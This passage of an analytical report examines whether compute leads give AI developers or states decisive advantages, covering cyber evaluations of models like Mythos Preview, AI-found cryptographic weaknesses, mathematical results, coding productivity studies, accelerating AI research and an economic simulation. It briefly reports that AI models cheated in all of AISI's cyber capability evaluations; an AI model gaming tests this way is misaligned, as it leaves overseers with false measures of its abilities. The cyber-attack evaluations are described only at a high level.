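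Kaplan's account is more convincing for 2026. By outside estimates, training GPT-4.5 took well over 10^26 FLOP, yet some Claude models trained with less than 10^26 FLOP advanced the frontier far beyond it. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) adds that progress at Anthropic roughly doubled in speed while growth in training compute did not accelerate. For 2023 to early 2025, the question stays open until developers publish the compute used for each model.

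Kaplan still describes compute as perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all need it. But the size of the final training run has become a poor guide to who is ahead. A lead in methods is also less secure than a lead in chips, since a rival can acquire methods through a leak or a departing employee.

### What the companies left out

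Both companies chose what to publish, but that matters little for some conclusions. The comparison between o3 and GPT-4.5 proves that lower loss doesn't always mean greater ability, whatever other results OpenAI withheld. Trends within one company's results are also fairly informative if the company keeps the test data and method fixed.

Comparisons between companies are much less reliable. Anthropic's index puts Fable 5.2 at 179.4 and GPT-6.2 Astra at 176.4, but 机器之心 notes that Anthropic tested its own models with their best internal settings and OpenAI's with public ones. Fable's three-point lead could come entirely from this difference in settings. The index also uses a different scale from Epoch AI's public version, on which Fable 5.1 scores 164 instead of 174.6.

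Anthropic's statement about compute is similarly incomplete. It gives a ceiling for "most" models without naming the exceptions or the amounts, so outsiders can't use it to calculate how efficient any particular Claude model is. The statement also supports a policy that Anthropic has promoted since June 2026, lowering the threshold for regulating large developers from 10^26 FLOP, the figure in California's and New York's AI laws, to 10^25. The statement may well be accurate, and a lower threshold would bind Anthropic too.

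Neither company has published both loss and training compute for each model. Those figures would help greatly in distinguishing a backlog from faster research. Anthropic also withheld relevant parts of METR's study. Davidson notes that the redactions cover several possible bottlenecks and the non-AI causes that probably contributed to faster progress in late 2025.

Unreleased models are the largest source of uncertainty about who is ahead. Anthropic's best internal model scored 186.3 in November, 6.9 points above Fable 5.2. That lead is more than twice the gap between Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, and larger than the 4.7-point gap between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. OpenAI's unreleased model also has a lower loss than any model the company sells, but Anthropic had no index score for it. A government that compared only released models could therefore misjudge the size of the lead, and perhaps which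 company held it.

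## Sudden gains observed in cybersecurity, cryptography and mathematics

Published indices and loss curves usually move a few points at a time. But in 2026, AI models for the first time took over simulated company networks unaided, found weaknesses in the mathematics that protects internet traffic, and proved conjectures that had been open for decades. These cases are the best evidence so far on whether a modest general gain can bring a decisive capability, and whether extra compute produces that capability.

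### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not release it to the public. On Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch index, the model scored 5.8 points above the trend of its predecessors. That trend had been rising by 13.6 points a year, so Mythos Preview was about five months ahead of it. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reports a larger jump, based on the steepest of Anthropic's estimates, in which the index rose 4.28 times as fast as before in the two months after Claude Opus 4.6. Much of the difference comes from how progress is counted, since a model that appears two months after the last one and is five months ahead of the trend represents about seven months of progress.

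The choice of index may also exaggerate the jump. Todd guesses in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Anthropic's index contains more coding and agent tasks than Epoch AI's, which depends more on mathematics at the top end.

Outside tests of hacking skill showed a more striking change. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". Taking full control of it requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average and never finished all 32. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and finished all 32 in three of ten attempts, which no model had done before. It also solved 73% of AISI's expert-level hacking puzzles. No model had succeeded at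 that level before April 2025.

Average progress through the network therefore rose by about 40%, while the rate of complete success rose from zero to 30%. Schaeffer and colleagues had shown that strict scoring can produce this pattern, but here the strict score matters most to an attacker who wants the whole network. Ten attempts is a small sample, though. If the two models were equally good and had three successes between them, Mythos Preview would get all three by chance about one time in ten.

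According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the length of hacking task that models complete with 80% reliability had been doubling every 4.7 months, so ordinary progress over five months would have slightly more than doubled it. Mythos Preview far exceeded that trend, but AISI can't say exactly by how much because the model solved all six of the longest tasks in the set, which take experts eight hours or more, on every attempt.

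The simulated networks were easier targets than real ones. AISI gave the models network access at the start, no defenders were watching, and models were not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks, but that its ability to attack well-defended ones was still unknown. In July, AISI reported that models had cheated in all its cyber capability evaluations, so some scores may overstate the models' skill.

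### Whether extra compute caused the jump

Anthropic has revealed little about how it made Mythos Preview. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes a passage in which the company credits human research. Anthropic says it interviewed the people involved and confirmed that they had no significant help from AI, but it doesn't publish the details. A research advance also doesn't rule out extra compute, since better methods may make a larger training run worth paying for.

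Indirect evidence suggests that Mythos Preview was a larger model than Opus, previously Anthropic's largest. Leaked information described a new tier above Opus. Mythos Preview also cost about five times as much to use, and larger models are more expensive to run. If it was five times as large, training it took about five times the compute with the same amount of text, or about 25 times with five times as much text.

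Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, guessed that Mythos Preview's training run took around 10^27 FLOP. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* points out that this would be roughly on the industry's long-run trend, so even a run that large need not have been unusual. If Mythos Preview fell under the ceiling of 10^26 FLOP that applied to most of Anthropic's 2026 models, the guess is also at least ten times too high.

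Claude Opus 4.7, a smaller model that Anthropic announced nine days after Mythos Preview, was only one point above the old trend. Mythos Preview's larger size could explain the difference, but so could a new method that came too late for Opus 4.7.

Compute for running the model had a clearer effect. AISI let models use up to 100 million tokens in each attempt at the network, and Mythos Preview was still improving at that limit. An attacker with more chips could therefore get further with the same model.

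More training compute probably contributed to the jump, but no public evidence separates its effect from that of better methods. The case doesn't show that a compute lead over OpenAI produced an ability that OpenAI lacked the means to match.

### How quickly rivals followed

Within a month of the announcement, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second model to finish one of AISI's simulated networks. By late July a Chinese model had finished one too.

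| Model | Developer | Results published in 2026 | Attempts that finished "The Last Ones" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | April | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | April | 3 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, later version | Anthropic | May | 6 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | May | 3 of 10 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | July | 1 of 10 |

The later version of Mythos Preview also finished a second network, which the first version had failed to finish. Anthropic therefore had a small advantage over OpenAI on these tests, and within weeks it was no longer the only company with a model that could finish the easier network.

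Kimi K3 is an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* describes its one successful attack, which again began with access to a deliberately vulnerable network. Moonshot AI, a company in Beijing, released the model on 16 July, 100 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. That delay is slightly shorter than the gap in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which reports that two other open models matched closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

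The gap was much wider on a harder test. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) that Kimi K3 was well below the newest frontier models at turning software flaws into working attacks. ThreatCluster's *Scmp Kimi K3 Cyber Capabilities Assessed* reports that Kimi K3 scored 32.2% on a benchmark of 41 such tasks, while the top American models averaged 76.2%. The American models achieved the most serious outcome, running any code the attacker likes on the target, on 20 tasks, while Kimi K3 achieved it on none.

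This is the clearest case in the evidence of a threshold capability that one side has and the other lacks. Someone who saw only the overall scores would have thought Kimi K3 had a little under half the skill of its rivals. A compute lead may have helped the American developers gain this capability, but the evaluation compared finished models, so it can't separate the effect of compute from that of training methods or work specifically on hacking skills.

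According to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), OpenAI judged in September that its Astra model had reached the "critical" level on the company's own scale of cyber risk, and initially limited the strongest capabilities to trusted testers. Anthropic had likewise kept Mythos Preview from the public. Both companies gave up some of the commercial value of being ahead to give defenders a head start.

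### Flaws found and flaws repaired

Defenders could use that head start to find flaws in their own software before attackers did. METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) records that Anthropic offered up to $100 million worth of Mythos Preview use for finding and fixing vulnerabilities. Finding flaws no longer needed much expertise. Anthropic said that engineers with no formal security training had asked the model to look for a serious flaw overnight and had a complete, working attack the next morning.

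METR's August note compares the number of flaws that software projects disclosed in 2026 with the numbers for earlier years. OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, disclosed 39 by early August, up from 6 in all of 2025. The data-transfer program cURL disclosed 36 by late June, up from 9 in 2025. Most of the extra flaws in both projects showed some sign that AI had helped find them. Microsoft was disclosing flaws at about two and a half times its 2025 rate, although only 1.3% of the disclosures credited AI. Disclosures of more severe flaws generally rose less.

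Attacks grew much more slowly than discoveries. According to figures from the security firm VulnCheck, cited by METR, disclosed flaws rose by 45% in the first half of 2026 compared with the previous six months, while flaws that attackers were known to have exploited rose by 10%. The share of flaws that attackers exploited therefore fell by about a quarter. Attackers often exploit a flaw months or years after its disclosure, so these figures could still change.

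Counts of disclosed flaws don't show how many others still need repair. Microsoft's figures do suggest that repairs can speed up too, because the company's flaws are dated, according to METR, by when it fixes and discloses them. But Microsoft has far more staff for this work than most software projects.

A developer with more compute can find more flaws, but that doesn't increase the number of maintainers who can check each report and write a safe repair. Slow repairs can therefore limit the value of a better model to a defender. An attacker, however, needs only one unrepaired flaw in the right place. The longer repairs take, the longer a rival who reaches the same level of skill can find and use flaws the leader discovered months before.

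### Weaknesses in cryptography

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) announced two new cryptographic attacks, both found with Mythos Preview. One seriously weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. The other sped up an existing attack on a shortened version of AES, the world's most widely used symmetric cipher, that scrambles data seven times instead of the full ten. Neither attack affected any system in use.

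These results did not require a new general gain, because they came from a model Anthropic had announced in April. Researchers had to give it the right problem and let it work. The HAWK research took about 60 hours, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Says Claude Found New Attacks on HAWK and Reduced-Round AES*, and Willison (2026) puts the cost of the tokens for the cryptography work at $100,000. Almost any government could afford that, but most lacked access to the model.

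The two attacks also differ in how confident their finder could be that they work. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) explains that anyone can check the HAWK attack by running it for a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme and seeing whether it recovers the secret keys. A modest speed-up of an attack that is still too slow to run has to be checked on paper. Even a computer-checked proof needs an expert to confirm that it proves the right statement.

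A more serious finding followed on 5 December, when Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) jointly announced that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms or publish their methods. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer "post-quantum" standards of NIST, the US standards agency, which rest on different mathematics.

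Nobody outside the companies knows how large a general gain was behind this. At the rate of progress before Mythos Preview, Anthropic's best internal model in November was about six months ahead of its best released model, but neither company has said which models found the weaknesses. The role of compute is also unclear. Both companies have far more compute than most developers, so a large amount may well be necessary, but any difference between the two did not prevent either from finding weaknesses.

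A strategist would most like to know how long one company knew of a weakness before the other did, but Anthropic and OpenAI chose not to publish exact dates. They made their discoveries separately, but not necessarily at the same time. If one of them was three months earlier, it could have kept the discovery to itself for those months. Both instead reported promptly to the US government, which therefore learned of the weaknesses before the public did and may have gained more from them than either company.

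Users can also limit what an attacker gains by moving to the newer standards, after which the weakness can't be used against their new messages. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to finish moving their own systems several years from now, but have brought the date forward to the first half of 2027. How long the advantage lasts therefore depends mainly on how fast everyone else moves. A spy agency that had secretly found a practical attack could keep reading the traffic of slow movers, along with any old messages it had recorded, however small its compute lead had become.

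In July, Willison relayed an argument that AI had become good at breaking ciphers at about the best possible time, because the world was already choosing replacements for its older methods and could discard the weak candidates. HAWK was one such candidate, but its weakness also shows that a method designed to resist quantum computers may not resist AI. If models weakened the replacements too, defenders would have no obvious alternative, and whoever found the weaknesses would keep their advantage much longer.

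### The wave of results in mathematics

Mathematics saw the largest change of the three fields. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved in the six months to early December, more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025, when the best year had four. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working with the company's internal models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed.

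OpenAI published results on 372 open problems on a single day in October. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report that OpenAI classed 63% of them as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. For 42% of the results, OpenAI supplied a complete proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. Within days OpenAI withdrew three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level.

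The general gain behind this wave looks modest by comparison. OpenAI's first large set of results, ten problems announced around the start of August, came from an internal version of Astra. The released GPT-6 Astra scored four points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol on Epoch AI's index, equal to three to four months of progress at the recent pace. But the wave had precursors. Quanta Magazine (2026) notes that 111 problems on a list of questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős changed from "open" to "solved" between January 2024 and August 2025. In some cases, someone had only found or confirmed an old solution.

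Compute for running the models was not much of an obstacle. Leech and colleagues estimate that each October result took, on average, about three hours of ordinary use of OpenAI's top subscription, which they very roughly price at $100 to $1,000. OpenAI had tried about 4,000 problems, so if every attempt cost the same, the total was between $400,000 and $4 million. The ten earlier results were similarly cheap. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, thezvi quotes OpenAI's figure of roughly $2,000 for the tokens needed to find the solutions, which Willison takes to be the price of each one.

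Some of the most important results were exceptions. In October, OpenAI's model proved a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis in a 199-page paper, and OpenAI said the proof did not come from its standard procedure. Leech and colleagues infer that it used far more than three hours of compute. A leader with more chips may therefore have an advantage on the hardest problems, even if a follower with the same model could have produced most of the other results.

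So far, none of this has given anybody much power over a rival. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) knew of no direct practical implications of any of the October results. He expects some of the ideas to prove useful once people understand them, but by then anyone who reads the papers can use them. Published methods already spread quickly. In May, OpenAI published a counterexample to a geometry conjecture of Erdős's, and within a week human researchers had adapted the technique to disprove another major conjecture, according to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings*.

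A mathematical discovery is worth more to its finder when it is useful to keep secret, as with a weakness in a cipher. Mathematics and cryptography require closely related skills, so the wave of proofs may be a warning of further findings in cryptography. If a developer or state kept such findings secret, counts of published results would not include them.

### Records that rise step by step

Other discoveries come in small steps. METR's August note describes a public contest to train a small image classifier to 94% accuracy as fast as possible on a single chip. An AI system from the company Hiverge cut the record of 2.59 seconds by about 23%, which is not an unusually large improvement for the contest. In a similar contest with a small language model, training time has fallen about 700-fold since 2019. AI had made five credited contributions by August, which accounted for a fairly small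 share of that progress.

A computer can check the results of both contests, as it can for the unsolved mathematical problems in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*, which are used to test models. Easy checking is supposed to help AI, so it can't fully explain sudden success elsewhere.

Part of the contrast comes from the form of the results, as with strict and partial scoring on benchmarks. Nine-tenths of a proof is not publishable, so a slight improvement in a model can make the difference between no result and a famous theorem. Intermediate progress is visible when the result is a record that can take many values.

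### Reported successes and unreported failures

Most of the cases so far are remarkable results. A developer that spends extra compute on a field and gets nothing has little reason to announce it, so headlines will overstate how often a lead produces a new ability. Willison noted that OpenAI announced its ten results in August without saying how many other problems it had tried and failed to solve. A writer at Understanding AI guessed that the model had solved at most 1% to 5% of the problems it attempted.

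Counts that include the failures are more useful. The October results cover 9% of the problems OpenAI posed, or about 6% counting only full solutions. The same Understanding AI writer noted in August that AI had solved 3 of the 50 open problems in FrontierMath, mostly the less interesting ones. djbinder's figure is much higher, at 32 in 100, and it is harder to dismiss because the list ranks problems by how often papers mention them, whether or not AI has solved them. But a problem's fame among mathematicians has little to do with its military or economic value.

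AISI's tests are also fairly safe from this bias, because AISI built its networks before testing Mythos Preview and reported the failures as well as the successes. However, the tests cover only one field, where people already expected trouble.

METR's August note comes closest to a survey that includes disappointing results. METR examined seven long-running records of improvement in algorithms, including the two training contests, and found no clear acceleration in any of them. The chess program Stockfish was still gaining about 50 Elo points a year from better software. The best proven bound on how fast a computer can multiply very large matrices had hardly moved since 2010. In June, *Where is the acceleration of science?* (Brand, 2026) similarly reported that papers on the preprint server arXiv contained no more results than before, whether counted as theorems, tables or figures.

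METR offers several possible reasons why some fields sped up and others didn't. People may have spent far more on looking for software flaws, in which case compute for running models explains part of the rise in flaws found. Some kinds of problem may be easier for models, or the records in some fields may be poor. Companies may also be hiding their progress, which matters most for algorithms that make AI more efficient, because a developer gains more by using such a discovery than by publishing it. METR uses public data, so it can't rule out a large acceleration inside the leading companies. Its data also end before the autumn's results.

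Selecting fields after the fact could make breakthroughs seem more likely than they are in any one field. Suppose that a general gain of five months gives a model a 5% chance of crossing an important threshold in any particular field. Across twenty unrelated fields, the chance of at least one crossing is 64%, so newspapers would accurately report a startling new ability after most such gains. But a government that had bought its compute lead for one field, chosen in advance, would have only a 5% chance of seeing such a breakthrough there.

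## Field studies and simulations of economic and research advantage

Breakthroughs are rare, and AI contributes to an economy or a laboratory mostly by speeding up ordinary work. Programming is the easiest such work to measure, because programmers adopted AI early and their tools record every change they make.

### What programmers gained

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured by the number of pull requests (proposed code changes) each engineer got accepted. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The company did not limit spending on AI tools, so conditions were very favourable for AI to raise output.

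Output doubled over ten months, from 21 pull requests a month per active developer to 44. The typical request also got larger, so developers had not just split the same work into smaller pieces. It is less certain how much of the rise AI caused, because developers chose when to start using the tools and how heavily to use them. The main estimate from He and colleagues, which compares developers with their coworkers in the same month, is a 46% rise. Two stricter methods gave average effects of only 14% and 18%, neither clearly different from zero, although He and colleagues think these methods understate a gain that grows with practice.

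Between July 2025 and April 2026, monthly spending on Claude Code, the company's main AI tool by then, rose from $42 to $856 per developer. Spending was about 20 times as high, but developers produced only 1.7 times as many pull requests. Even if the extra spending caused the whole increase, ten times the spending brought only about 1.5 times the output. Some of the spending replaced an older tool, so the true return may have been somewhat better. Still, a rival with a tenth of the inference budget would have produced far more than a tenth of the output.

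The number of pull requests at the company tripled while the number of people reviewing them grew by half, so each reviewer had twice as many to check. The company coped mainly by using AI to review code as well. The share of requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that an AI reviewed rose from 19% to 84%. Developers did not have to undo a larger share of changes afterwards, which is reassuring, but that measure would miss code that works today and is hard to maintain in three years.

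*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) describes pull requests outpacing human reviewers at other companies too. In its survey, developers who used AI for reviewing found it no easier to keep up than those who didn't.

More coding also need not lead to a proportional increase in finished software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found in 2026 that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match. A company that judged its lead by lines of code would therefore have greatly overestimated how much more software it was releasing to customers.

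### How the slowest step limits the total

A simple formula, which computer scientists know as Amdahl's law, explains why so much of the gain disappears. If AI speeds up a share s of the work by a factor of k and leaves the rest alone, the whole job speeds up by

1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

The first term in the denominator is the time that the untouched work still takes. However large k becomes, that time stays the same.

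| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Total speed-up if k = 10 | Total speed-up if k = 100 | Most that any k can give |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

Suppose the leader's AI works 100 times as fast as a person and the follower's works 10 times as fast. If AI can do 80% of the job, the leader finishes only about a third faster than the follower. If AI can do 99% of it, the leader finishes more than five times as fast. The leader's gain from the same tenfold edge in speed therefore depends on how much of the work neither side's AI can do.

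Extra chips mostly raise k, the speed of the automated work, because they let a developer run more copies of a model. Raising s, the share of work that is automated, usually takes a better model or an organisation willing to let the model do more. In the 80% row, the follower starts at 3.6. It would reach 9.2 by extending its AI to 99% of the work at the same speed, but only 4.8 by making the AI ten times as fast. Even a small improvement in the model can raise s if it makes the model just reliable enough to take over another step.

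The programmers' results are consistent with this. If coding became 2.8 times as fast and releases rose 1.3-fold, then coding made up the equivalent of a little over a third of the work of releasing software. This estimate is rough because the 2.8 figure comes from a 180% increase, which was the top of the range. The company that He and colleagues studied removed a bottleneck by letting AI review AI-written code.

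The formula assumes that the mix of work stays fixed. In practice the limit is less strict, because people who spend less time coding can help with the reviewing, and a firm can choose projects that need less of whatever is scarce.

### How much AI speeds up AI research

AI research matters more than other software work because a developer that speeds it up gets better models sooner, but this research is hard to study from outside.

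METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a small experiment that randomly assigned participants to use either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 to make a training script run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of their own time to get as far as people with Opus 4.6 got in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The random assignment is an improvement on the company data of He and colleagues, who could not separate the effects of different models. But METR calls this a pilot, a script's running time is unusually easy to measure, and speeding up a script takes a different skill from choosing which experiment to run.

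The most thorough study of a whole developer is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks examining scores for released and unreleased models, training compute, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 people. The team's main estimate was that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier pace. It tentatively credited AI with about 80% of the current speed-up, but thought other causes had mattered more in late 2025. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the speed-up.

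The twofold figure is uncertain. Lorica reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when the analysis includes other developers' models. The 1.4 figure is the relevant one for rivalry, because some of Anthropic's acceleration may have been catching up, as nostalgebraist suspects.

Outsiders also can't check much of the reasoning. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. METR adds that much of this evidence was open to more than one interpretation. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further, but the redactions cover METR's analysis of bottlenecks, which would interest a strategist most.

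The finding surprised people who follow the field closely. Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. In its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

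### What a doubling requires of researchers

Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the overall pace of progress doubled, researchers must have sped up by much more than that. If chips and methods each used to contribute half the growth in effective compute, and chips keep growing at the old rate, methods must improve three times as fast for the overall growth rate to double. If methods used to contribute two-thirds, they must improve 2.5 times as fast.

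Cotra also assumes that researchers' labour and compute for experiments matter equally in finding better methods, so that progress rises with the square root of each. For methods to improve two to three times as fast, researchers would then have to work four to nine times as fast. Easy ideas run out sooner when researchers work faster, which raises Cotra's guess to about ten times. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve times.

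According to the bottleneck formula, a tenfold speed-up is possible only if AI has sped up at least 90% of what a researcher does, including reading, planning and making sense of results. The evidence from code alone supports a smaller speed-up. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated a speed-up of more than two times from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code a day as in 2021–2024. The calculation assumes that each line is worth as much as it used to be, and some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the conclusion.

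The need for such a large speed-up also depends on what else changed. Tadepalli points out that a company whose researchers suddenly work faster has every reason to give them more compute for experiments. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, which is a different budget. In the model Tadepalli borrows from Greenblatt, software progress is proportional to

(labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

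If labour and research compute both grew 2.5-fold, methods would improve 2.5 times as fast, and compute would account for 45% of the speedup. Tadepalli concludes that AI's share of Anthropic's acceleration is below half once the extra compute is counted. Nobody outside Anthropic knows how much its research compute grew, so this shows only that METR's 80% figure could easily be too high.

The two explanations have different consequences for rivals. A follower can buy access to good AI models, sometimes from the leader itself, and use them to speed up its own researchers, but it can't buy the leader's chips as easily.

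### When research accelerates itself

So far, people have directed the research. Forecasters such as Davidson ask what would happen if AI did all of it while the number of chips stayed fixed. Better software would mean more or better AI systems doing research, and they would improve the software further. But each improvement is harder to find than the last, so progress could speed up or slow down depending on which effect is stronger.

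The parameter r is the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of research effort. If r is above 1, each doubling of efficiency supplies more than enough extra research for the next, so the doublings speed up. If r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the one before.

The table shows how much this affects a lead, assuming that the first doubling takes six months, that twice as many AI researchers do twice as much research, and that the follower makes the same progress as the leader six months later, without copying anything.

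| r | Time for the leader's efficiency to double ten times | Leader's efficiency then, relative to the follower's |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 12 years | 1.15 times |
| 1 | 5 years | 2 times |
| 1.2 | 3 years | 6 times |
| 2 | 20 months | about 110 times |

All four leaders begin with the same six-month lead, which is worth a factor of two at the start. The lead almost vanishes if r is 0.8 and becomes overwhelming if r is 2. A strategist who knew the exact size of the lead but not r could therefore predict very little about its eventual value.

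The value of r is hard to estimate. The usual method divides the past growth of algorithmic efficiency by the growth of research effort. Ho and colleagues estimate that efficiency grows by a factor of 2.8 a year, or about one and a half doublings. If research effort doubled in the same year, r would be about 1.5, and if effort quadrupled, r would be about 0.75. Either number is defensible, because developers don't publish how many people work on algorithms, and a headcount wouldn't measure their skill. Methods that help mainly large models may also distort the estimate, though Davidson expects this effect to be small.

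The need for compute to run experiments is a more serious objection. In Greenblatt's model, labour has an exponent of only 0.55. If AI multiplies the number of researchers while research compute stays fixed, only the labour part of research effort grows, and r has to exceed 1/0.55, or about 1.8, before research accelerates itself. Many values of r that would count as explosive in the simple version fall below this threshold.

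A good reply to this is that a method that halves the compute needed for training also halves the compute needed for many experiments, so better software lets researchers run more experiments on the same chips. If the compute needed for experiments fell exactly as fast as models became more efficient, the threshold would return to 1. Whether it does depends on how many ideas researchers can test on small models, and the experiments with small models gave mixed results about this.

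METR's finding doesn't settle whether r exceeds 1. Even with r well below 1, AI could double the pace of progress once, after which the pace would level off. Better evidence that r exceeds 1 would be a pace that kept rising while staff and research compute grew no faster than before.

### RAND's model of two economies

A developer's research lead is only one way an advantage can compound. The RAND economist Tobias Sytsma models several at once in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, which tracks a leading and a lagging economy for 20 years after the arrival of AI that can do any human job.

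The model tracks the gaps between the two economies. The technology gap x is how much better the leader's AI is, the deployment gap z is how much more widely the leader uses AI, and the hardware gap h is how much more computing infrastructure the leader has. All are logarithms of ratios, so a gap of zero means parity. Leaving aside the leader's temporary head start, they change like this:

rate of change of x = λx·x + β·z

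rate of change of z = λz·z + ρ·x

rate of change of h = λh·h + μ·y

Here y is the income gap, which depends on technology, deployment and investment. The λ terms describe how each gap changes on its own. A negative λ means the follower copies and catches up. The other terms connect the gaps. Using AI more widely improves it (β), better AI gets used more widely (ρ), and higher income pays for more hardware (μ). If the leader tries to use more AI than its hardware can run, the model slows the growth of z, and only the AI that runs improves the technology.

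Two conditions define four cases, which differ in how a lead can grow.

| | Hardware is plentiful | Hardware limits the use of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Investment adjusts quickly | Wider use improves AI, which leads to wider use | Income from AI buys the hardware that lifts the limit |
| Investment adjusts slowly | The same loop, but incomes diverge later | Income, hardware and use reinforce each other with delays |

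With plentiful hardware and a negative λx, the gaps grow whenever β × ρ is larger than λx × λz, meaning that the loop between use and quality is stronger than the follower's ability to catch up. This can happen even if neither side has AI that improves itself. A shortage of chips can restrain a lead, but it can also protect one, because the leader can pull away by spending its extra income on data centres that the follower can't afford.

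Sytsma had no firm values for most of these parameters, so he ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws the values at random many times and counts the outcomes. He drew 4,000 sets from wide ranges, with investment adjusting quickly in half the runs and slowly in the rest. The leader's head start lasted 3, 6, 12 or 24 months. Some of the results were:

| Head start | Investment | Gap closes | Gap grows but stays under 100-fold | Income gap reaches 100-fold |
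|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Fast | 20% | 34% | 46% |
| 3 months | Slow | 24% | 38% | 39% |
| 24 months | Fast | 22% | 16% | 62% |
| 24 months | Slow | 20% | 21% | 58% |

Making the head start eight times as long hardly changed how often the gap closed, but it did change how far apart the economies were after 20 years in the runs where the gap grew. Whether a lead was self-reinforcing depended on the strength of the feedback loops, much as it depended on r for research.

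In the middle group of runs, the gap in wealth would in theory have kept growing forever. After 20 years, though, the leader was on average only about 30% richer, which very few governments would call decisive.

### How much the ranges decide

The proportion of runs that end in dominance mostly reflects how one parameter, λx, was sampled, so it isn't an estimate of the probability of dominance. When λx is positive, a technology lead grows by itself. Sytsma drew λx evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so it was positive in about five runs out of eight. About 78% of those runs reached a 100-fold income gap, compared with only about 5% of the rest. If λx had been positive in a quarter of the runs, and these rates had stayed the same, the overall share would have been about 24% instead of 51%.

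A positive λx is also a stronger assumption than it seems. Because x is a logarithm, doubling it squares the ratio between the two sides' technology levels. When λx is 0.50, its top value, x doubles every 1.4 years, so a twofold lead in technology becomes fourfold, then 16-fold, then 256-fold in a little over four years.

Sytsma derives that top value from work by Eth and Davidson, who estimated that software efficiency had recently doubled about every six months and thought automation might make progress three to six times as fast. He uses a factor of four and assumes that half of software progress counts towards general technology and that a quarter of the speed-up remains after the follower copies the leader. The quarter is a guess, and if only a tenth remained, the top value would be about 0.2.

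The ranges for β and ρ bias the results in the same direction. Both run from 0 to 1, and Sytsma acknowledges that there is no evidence to narrow them. If the technology and deployment gaps would each halve every five years on their own, the feedback loop between use and quality is strong enough to overcome this narrowing in about 90% of random draws, provided hardware is plentiful. Yet more than half of the runs with a negative λx still converged, mainly because of hardware constraints.

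The model is still useful. It shows that an economy can pull away without self-improving AI, and it gives governments something specific to watch, such as how fast the leader turns income into data centres. It can't be used to estimate how likely dominance is, and Sytsma doesn't claim that it can.

### Acting before the gap widens

Sytsma also tested two policies the follower could use to fight back after the leader has become five times as rich. "Full-stack denial" slows the leader's research and restricts its hardware, while "ecosystem containment" limits how widely the leader's AI spreads to other markets.

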